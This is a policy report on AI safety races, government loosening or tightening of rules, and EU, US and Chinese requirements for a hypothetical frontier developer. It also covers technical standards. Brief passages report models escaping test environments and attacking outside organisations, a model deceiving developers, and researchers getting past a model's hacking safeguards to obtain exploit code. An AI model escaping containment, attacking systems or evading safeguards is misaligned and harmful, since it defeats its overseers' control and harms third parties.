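- Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
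- Its score is *c* − *s*, so every bit of safety costs the same amount of speed. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

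Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of just under *s* − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is then worth 1 − *e* to the follower. Overtaking is not worthwhile if *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which rearranges to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

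With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The leader cannot be more careful without being overtaken. If it chose 0.3, the follower could win by dropping to just under 0.1, and would prefer that small chance of success to the zero it gets from losing. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.5. The follower then expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from losing and slightly less than 0.3 from overtaking, so it does not try to overtake. A lead of 0.4 or more would allow complete safety at this enmity.

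The formula partly supports Aschenbrenner's view that a country with a comfortable lead can be careful. But halving the hostility between the teams improves safety as much as doubling the lead, and in the model, the lead comes from luck rather than from racing.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that having more teams usually raises the risk of disaster, and so does having more information. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, their formulas give an average disaster risk of about 67% for two teams that know each other's capabilities and 83% for five such teams. If two teams don't know any capabilities, even their own, the risk is 50%. Teams that know a race is close cut their precautions deeply, while teams without that information have to choose a level of precaution that suits an average race.

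The model leaves out a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues mention that real teams would be unsure of one another's capabilities, might hate some rivals more than others, and would act over time instead of once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the model hurts every team equally. The model also has no customers who prefer safe products, and no governments. The absence of governments matters here because a team is not a country. OpenAI and Google both have to obey American law, so Congress wouldn't need China's agreement to stop them from undercutting each other on safety. The model applies most directly to companies that no common rule binds, and to governments that consider one another's rules when choosing their own.

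### Later models and an experiment

In a race to the bottom, companies could keep cutting safety until winning was barely worth it, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Later papers model the conditions under which competitors would stop sooner. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many rounds, in which careful developers use extra resources and move more slowly than careless ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a state that is well behind will not use a risky technology before it has caught up, provided that hostility is moderate. Information about rivals is also less clearly harmful in this newer work. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states that learn about their rivals' capabilities may discover that they are far apart, and then compete less.

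*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is low, both companies race. If it is high, the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At risk levels in between, either outcome can sustain itself. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a company can build a hidden lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the reverse, and the difference comes from letting the companies react to each other. A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), shows that companies may keep racing until disaster strikes if they are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, or do not trust it to be rational.

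*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much difference competition makes. In its model, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, would cut the probability only to about 54%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so none of these figures is a forecast. But they illustrate why rules about safety spending may fall short if companies remain free to race.

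Evidence about how people behave is scarcer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which added to the risk of a setback at the end. Players were not significantly more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

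The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice, and players tended to answer an unsafe choice with one of their own. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. It was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first moves, and the researchers had not planned this part of the analysis in advance. Players in a short game are also a poor stand-in for a government with advisers and voters. Still, the finding that people copy a rival's risk-taking is consistent with a race to the bottom.

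### Whether a race to the bottom is happening

Governments have loosened, or tried to loosen, some rules. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), the Trump administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress rejected. Trump then signed an order that threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. When China issued its generative AI rules in 2023, it dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft.

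In a true race to the bottom, though, each government loosens its rules because a rival's are laxer. The American case does not fit this description well. In January 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, defended the repeal of Biden's order by saying that it had held American companies back regardless of whether China would do the same to its own. But China had had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and the United States had no comparable federal law. American officials were responding to Chinese laxity that was largely imaginary. A mistaken belief can still weaken rules, as the security dilemma suggests, but better information might correct it.

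As with the American build-up, it is hard to tell fear of China from ordinary lobbying. In their submissions for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI and Google both asked the federal government to override state laws and appealed to national security. But a company that sells nationwide has good reason to dislike fifty sets of rules even without foreign competitors. The two companies would probably have asked for this anyway, though competition with China gave them a better argument for it.

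The voluntary order of June 2026 had similarly mixed origins. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from a lobbying firm, says that Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks, who had left government, raised concerns. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that industry had complained of overregulation, and that the draft had asked for 90 days of early access, compared with 30 in the signed order. Trump himself worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026). Domestic pressure seems to have decided at least the timing, while foreign competition was the reason given in public.

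The EU's delay was partly practical. The Commission said that companies could not reasonably comply until the standards bodies had finished the technical standards that explain how, and those were late. This would have been a problem even without a foreign rival. But European politicians were also worried about competitiveness. Tomić and Dragičević describe how the debate over EU regulation, once mainly about economic growth, came to treat heavy rules as a strategic weakness amid American and Chinese rivalry. The late standards made some delay necessary, and this worry may explain why there was so little resistance to it.

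China's 2023 change to its AI rules is the most plausible example of a government loosening regulation because of foreign competition. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that lenient regulation may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But the government kept its security assessments and its controls on political content. It makes such decisions in private, so outsiders have to guess its reasons from the published drafts.

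Several rules moved toward stronger oversight in 2026. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees new caution in two American directives from June: the order on early access and a national security memorandum. An article in China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but also promises support for AI research. Only the EU measure binds developers directly, and the Chinese article is a general instruction that depends on later rules. Still, the three governments would be unlikely to take these steps if they were in an all-out race to the bottom.

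Governments have postponed or attacked rules on everyday uses of AI while paying more attention to the most capable models, which fits a split in safety policy better than a general decline. The United States shifted after Mythos had shown what such a model could do to computer security. This roughly matches Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which restraint becomes easier to sustain as the danger grows.

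Stricter safety rules can also serve private interests. Fudenberg and Koh note that when the heads of the leading American AI companies supported slowing frontier development in September 2026, critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect those companies from new competitors. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development. Gan expects the companies to keep racing as fast as before, since each still gains as much by speeding up.

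## What the EU, the United States and China require of AI developers

Suppose an American company, Acme, wants to release the same frontier chatbot in the EU, the United States and China in December 2026. Acme has annual sales of €20 billion. It trained the underlying model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and keeps the trained parameters secret. Each jurisdiction has its own ruleset, meaning the laws, official orders and required standards that a developer must meet there.

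OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so no American company is quite in this position. The closest real cases are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, which has users in all three places. But an American company is a better example because the US government has more ways to stop it.

### The European Union

Acme's duties in the EU begin before it launches a model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Acme must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed this threshold. Because Acme is based outside the EU, it also needs a legal representative there.

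Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, explain the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Because Acme's model counts as a systemic risk, Acme must also test it, partly by attacking it as a hostile user would. It must reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, but the Act does not set a passing standard for any of these duties.

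A Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Nearly 1,000 participants helped to draft it, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. If it signed, Acme would examine four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. It would decide in advance how much of each risk it could accept, bring in outside testers in most cases, and send the AI Office a report on the model around the time of launch. If the model contributed to a serious incident, Acme would have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

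OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were on the first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that did not sign, such as Meta, have the same legal duties under the Act as those that did, but they have to find their own way of proving that they meet them.

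EU officials do not approve models before launch. Acme can release its chatbot once it has completed the required documents, even if no official has read them. After release, the Commission's powers include ordering a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A fine of 3% of turnover would cost Acme up to €600 million.

The chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Acme must also put a machine-readable mark in the text, pictures, sound and video that the chatbot generates.

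The delay to the AI Act gives Acme little relief because it concerns high-risk systems, such as hiring software that a customer might build on Acme's chatbot. These systems will need risk management, activity logs and human oversight. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that it expected to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. The duties for uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

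The European Parliament and the member states' governments restored some duties the Commission had proposed dropping and added a ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, so Acme needs safeguards against requests for such images if its chatbot can edit photographs. The maximum fine for breaking one of the Act's bans is 7% of turnover, or €1.4 billion in Acme's case.

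The Commission may soon use its new powers for the first time, in a case about accidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the EU's inquiry public in October. By 6 December the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

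The Commission's main difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers were already disputing whether the Act covers the incidents in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose, a definition that fits a model's escape poorly. If the Commission loses this argument, a developer could let its own staff use its most dangerous model and face little risk under EU law until it put the model on the market.

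### The United States

No federal statute requires Acme to register its chatbot or test it before release. Under the White House order of June 2026, Acme can voluntarily ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, Acme can give officials up to 30 days' early access, and the officials help choose the trusted partners that get the model next.

Acme has to ask because the threshold depends on classified tests of hacking ability. The EU's criteria are public, as the law firm Cooley notes in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). The rest of the US framework is secret too. Officials presented it to more than a dozen companies at the White House on 4 August, according to Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), published by the Chinese business news service Yicai. A nonprofit sued for the documents and reached an agreement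 with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key ones.

At the August meeting, officials said the tests would leave out open-weight models for now. This exclusion puts the leading Chinese models outside the framework, and it means Acme could avoid the tests by publishing its parameters. Joseph Hoefer, of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, argues in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework could never have dealt with Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

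The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that a major developer could decline to take part, or that 30 days could be too short to find a serious problem. The testers' independence is in doubt too. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

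### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On paper, then, Acme could ignore the federal government. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 suggests that this would be unwise.

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

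Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June. The department uses these letters to notify a single company that it needs an export licence for particular transactions. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let selected partners use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day.

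Anthropic and the US government disagree about whether the danger was real. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had good reason to want this result. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), so outsiders have little evidence to judge the government's side.

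The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no earlier case in which the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its parameters or source code. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the letter annulled. Members of Congress asked about the legal basis in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reports.

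Just Security had argued that the courts would immediately block a compulsory permit scheme with no basis in statute. That may be right, but a ruling could still come too late to help a company that has just launched a product. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and few lawsuits finish that quickly.

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". OpenAI released the model broadly only after the administration agreed in July. When the controls on Fable ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CyberScoop.

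*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to licensing in practice because every new model faces the threat of another letter. Adam Conner, who wrote it, works for the think tank, which opposes the administration, but he accepts that another president might have acted the same way against Mythos. Conner (2026) again called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare in October. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly told Yicai that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

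Conner is right about the effect on the largest American developers. But under a normal licensing system, applicants know what to submit, how long a decision will take and how to appeal, and Acme knows none of this. It may legally release its chatbot without asking anyone, and could then receive a letter three days later. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing, because officials act after the release and without agreed thresholds. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, so a grudge is hard to rule out.

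If Acme defied such a letter, it could face civil fines under export control law of up to twice the value of the transaction. A wilful breach is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

### American state laws

Acme's clearest written duties in the United States come from California. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Acme must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

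Acme must report a serious incident to California's emergency services office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the state cannot stop a release. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, generally requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

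Another California law, in effect since August 2026, requires large providers to put hidden marks in the pictures, video and sound their systems generate, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. The law does not cover text, so most of what Acme's chatbot produces would be marked in Europe but not in California.

The Trump administration wants to remove many of these state laws. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed moratorium from a budget bill, Trump issued an order in December 2025 telling several federal agencies to act against the laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). Because a president cannot repeal a state law by order, the administration needs a court or Congress to do it. It set up a task force of lawyers in January 2026 to challenge the laws, and in March it asked Congress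 to override them. Its aim was a single "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the Framework Does–and Does Not Do*.

Under the March proposal, states could no longer regulate how companies develop AI or hold developers liable for other people's misuse of it. States would keep their consumer protection laws, which Cooley's *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026) describes as one of their main grounds for regulating consumer AI. The proposal would probably override SB 53, because that law regulates developers directly, but a state could still sue Acme for misleading its customers.

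The big developers disagree about how the United States should regulate AI. Gao reports that OpenAI wants California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt as the national rule. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong, and it wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Google would rather have an industry-backed body, under federal supervision, check voluntary safety audits.

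Congress is considering several bills. The House's FRONTIER Act has bipartisan support, and the Center for American Progress sees it and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the dangers of frontier models and the president's power over them. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require certain models to be tested before release. Until one of these bills becomes law, Acme has to plan around state statutes that may not last and federal powers that no statute clearly grants.

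### China

China is the only one of the three where Acme needs permission before it launches. It would first need a company in China to run the service, with telecoms licences that foreign-owned firms struggle to get. It would then have to register the chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, under the Interim Measures on generative AI, which seven government departments issued in 2023. The measures cover services that people in mainland China can use. A laboratory that builds a model for research, or a company that builds one for its own staff, does not have to register it.

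Acme would send the CAC's provincial office a security assessment, its test questions, its lists of banned keywords and an account of where its training data came from. Officials would also question the chatbot themselves. A technical document from 2024, which has since become a national standard, sets out what they expect. Acme needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, ethnic discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. In a sample of at least 1,000 answers, 90% must be acceptable.

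The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a second list that it should answer. The second list includes questions about China's political system and history, so Acme's chatbot could not pass by avoiding politics altogether.

China's Interim Measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that calls for the overthrow of the socialist system or undermines national unity, along with more widely banned material such as pornography and incitement to violence. When a chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop the output, retrain the model and report the case to the regulator.

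China's labelling rules are the most detailed of the three. Since September 2025, providers have had to attach a visible or audible label to AI-generated content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. A mandatory national standard specifies how. Users may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

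Acme would also have little time to report a cyberattack. Under rules in force since November 2025, an ordinary network operator must tell the provincial regulator about a larger security incident within four hours, a much shorter deadline than any in the EU or California. But these rules are about computer networks, and it is doubtful that they would cover a model that deceived its developers during a test.

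China's fines are small by comparison. The amended Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum to 10 million yuan, or about €1.2 million, which Acme earns in roughly half an hour. The greater risk for Acme would be losing the market, since the regulator can refuse registration, suspend a service or block one that operates from abroad. Enforcement also seems to be growing. The University of Turku describes national campaigns against the misuse of AI and action by local regulators against unregistered services. In February 2026 the market regulator publicised ordinary consumer protection cases against people who had set up fake DeepSeek websites.

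In April 2026, ten departments issued a trial guideline on AI ethics. It requires companies to set up ethics committees and requires outside experts to review some projects, including systems that can sway public opinion or make safety-critical decisions without a human. If Acme sold its chatbot as a companion, it would also have to consider the measures on human-like AI that regulators published in draft in December 2025. These cover emotional manipulation, the protection of children and the use of private conversations as data.

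A safety framework that the Chinese authorities endorsed in September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, which also worry the AI Office. But the framework is only guidance, so Acme could probably register its chatbot in China without showing whether the model helps people make a biological weapon.

### Where the rulesets overlap

The law professor Anu Bradford describes the American approach to AI as market-driven, the European one as rights-oriented and the Chinese one as state-led. Her description is more careful than the common summary that the EU regulates AI, the United States does not, and China controls it. Another scholar, Wenlong Li, objects that such labels hide the gap between the written rules and how officials enforce them, and events in 2026 support this objection.

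The EU has the most complete law, but it lets companies release models without permission, and by early December the Commission had not fined anyone under its new powers over general-purpose models. The US government has far fewer written rules, but it used one letter to cut off users worldwide from a leading model. China controls political speech, and its registration process would be the hardest for Acme to complete. But many Chinese rules address the same problems as Western ones, such as fraud, unlabelled fakes and child safety, and the registration rules do not apply to models that the public cannot use.

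The second part of *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* correctly finds that the EU, the United States and China all concentrate on uses they consider risky and want people to know when AI has made something. This overlap is most useful for labelling, because a hidden mark does much the same job everywhere. The three governments' tests have less in common. A chatbot that accurately described the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would fail in China, but neither the EU's AI Office nor the US National Security Agency would have reason to object. The EU and US tests are more alike, since both examine whether a model can help with cyberattacks, though only the EU's routinely cover loss of control.

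For Acme's chatbot, the three compare as follows:

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Acme tests for severe risks, such as help with weapons, and reports to the AI Office | Officials test hacking ability if Acme volunteers; California makes Acme publish its risk assessments | Acme and officials test the chatbot's answers, mainly for banned content, before registration |
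| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 4 hours for larger network security incidents |
| Labelling | Hidden marks in text, pictures, sound and video | Hidden marks in pictures, sound and video in California | Visible and hidden labels under a mandatory standard |
| Who can stop the chatbot | The Commission, after release | The Commerce Department, by requiring an export licence | The CAC, before or after release |
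| Main penalties | Fines of up to €600 million for most breaches; withdrawal of the model | Export fines or prison for defying a licence requirement; up to $1 million per violation in California | Suspension or blocking of the service; fines of up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law |
| Main purpose | To protect safety and fundamental rights across a single market | To keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries without losing the American lead | To preserve political control and social stability while spreading AI through the economy |

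## Technical standards and who writes them

Laws about AI usually leave the engineering details to technical standards. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a company that makes high-risk hiring software to have a quality management system and lists the topics the system must cover. But it does not specify how often to retest the software or who should approve a change to it. Most of the people who write the standards work for companies, and their committees get far less attention than a parliament does.

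### From proposal to vote

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which ISO and IEC run jointly (its full name is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42). Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, represents the United States, and the Standardization Administration (SAC), a government agency, represents China. The EU has no vote, but many of its member states do. A standard typically takes about three years:

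1. A national body proposes a project. It goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and at least five promise to supply experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft. The head of the group, called the convenor, looks for consensus, which means that no important participant still has a serious objection.
3. National bodies comment on the draft, and the working group revises it.
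4. National bodies vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.
5. If the working group then makes technical changes, the members vote again on the final text. ISO and IEC publish it if it passes.

Each country has one vote, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's. If the only voters are 30 participating members, eight of them can block a draft. European countries could block one together, which China could not do alone. But the working group settles most of the content before the vote. Whoever writes the first draft chooses its structure and wording, and everyone else has to argue for changes.

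Other bodies that write AI standards differ in who decides and who pays:

| Body | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 (ISO and IEC) | National bodies, with one vote each | Mostly the experts' employers |
| ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency | Governments, though companies help to draft and can object | Governments, and companies through membership fees |
| JTC 21 (CEN-CENELEC) | National bodies, with more weight for larger countries | Mostly the experts' employers, with EU grants |
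| NIST, a US government agency | The agency itself, after public comment | US taxpayers |
| SAC/TC28/SC42 (China) | A committee of officials, companies and researchers, under SAC | Companies and the state |

In 2021, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write AI standards. European Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but do not draft. The EU also subsidises European experts through StandICT, a programme that the Commission says has paid over €7 million to more than 900 of them. That is roughly €8,000 each, which pays for little of an engineer's time, so experts still depend mainly on their employers.

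The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no members and holds no votes, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. In 2025 it began writing "zero drafts", early texts that it offers to standards bodies as a starting point.

The Chinese committee mirrors the international SC 42 and takes its number from it. It prepares Chinese contributions to the international work and writes China's own AI standards. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs its secretariat. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) counts 344 planned or existing standards in China's national AI programme in December 2025, up from 280 in July. SESEC is a project that the EU and the European standards bodies fund to follow Chinese standards and promote European ones. It reports that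 foreign companies can take part, but that Siemens was the only foreign company to work on the first two parts of a series on large AI models.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

In the EU, a standard gains force through the presumption of conformity. If a product meets a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law assumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that the authorities then have to prove otherwise. A company may comply in some other way, but it then has to make its own case to the authorities. Most companies will probably prefer to follow the standard.

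China can make a standard compulsory. Under a reform that took effect in 2018, only national standards can be mandatory, according to the Dutch think tank Clingendael. The code GB marks a mandatory standard, GB/T a voluntary one and GB/Z a guidance document. China's labels for AI-generated content are based on a GB standard. In practice, the difference between mandatory and voluntary standards can be small. A chatbot must pass a test before registration, and the test questions come from a GB/T standard. A developer that ignored this voluntary standard would be unlikely to get its chatbot registered.

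Large buyers can also make a standard hard to avoid. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes government purchasing as an incentive that can sway companies without a new law. China may soon use this incentive. A voluntary standard from October 2025, GB/T 46347, grades how well an organisation manages AI risks, and CESI has announced trial assessments in the software, internet, finance and defence industries. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) warns European companies to expect requests for such assessments from state-affiliated and large private customers. This is a forecast, but SESEC has seen other voluntary Chinese standards become conditions for doing business.

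The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety. In 2002 Peru used this rule to defeat an EU regulation on which fish could be sold as sardines. In 2004 American officials accused China of creating a trade barrier by making its own Wi-Fi security standard, WAPI, compulsory. China shelved the plan, and in 2006 the members of ISO and IEC voted against making WAPI an international standard.

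The rule gives governments a reason to care about international standards they don't want to use, because another country might cite one against them. It is much weaker for AI than for goods such as sardines, because the agreement covers goods and so applies more clearly to a surgical robot than to a chatbot used over the internet. The exception for legitimate aims is also broad. And since December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases, so a government can stall a ruling it dislikes by appealing.

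### The first harmonised standard for the AI Act

The European quality-management standard, EN 18286, reached the Official Journal more than three years after the Commission requested it. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

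The timetable was never realistic. When the Commission made its request, the Parliament and the member states had not yet agreed on the AI Act. The final text appeared in July 2024, nine months before the first deadline, and an international standard takes about three years to write even when the law it supports is not changing.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out emergency measures that the bodies' technical boards adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would still go to its working group for final comments and then to a public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and anyone with an interest can comment. If the result was positive, the boards would skip the formal vote that normally follows, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments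 in the next version of the standard.

This saves time but could allow standards to be published with known faults. Suppose a trade union points out during the enquiry that a draft on data quality would miss a common form of discrimination. JTC 21 could publish the draft anyway and correct it later. If the Commission had cited the first version in the meantime, companies that followed it would enjoy the presumption of conformity despite the fault. The Commission can guard against this by refusing to cite a poor standard, but it would be under pressure to accept one that was already late.

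EN 18286 was further along than most of the other drafts, and its public enquiry was due to begin within weeks of the boards' decision. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. A company could have followed the standard in August, but doing so has brought the presumption of conformity only since October.

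According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard explains how a provider of high-risk AI can meet Article 17 of the EU AI Act. A company that sells hiring software, for example, needs written procedures for designing and testing the software, managing its data, watching for problems after the sale and reporting serious incidents. It must also decide which managers are responsible for what.

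Many companies already have certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, which sounds similar to EN 18286 but suits any organisation that develops or uses AI, including a bank that buys all its systems from suppliers. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept. It must assess how its AI might affect individuals and society, but no outside authority tells it what result is good enough. EN 18286 is primarily for providers that place high-risk systems on the EU market, and it is based on what the AI Act requires of them rather than on their own objectives. The European Commission says that it prefers international standards but that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the Act. If another country challenged EN 18286 at the WTO, the EU would probably have to defend this judgment.

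A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 therefore does not give a company the presumption of conformity, although it may be able to reuse much of the paperwork. Even EN 18286 covers only part of what the company needs. The other requested standards were still unfinished in October 2026, so the maker of the hiring software could show that it was well managed but had no harmonised standard for the software's accuracy.

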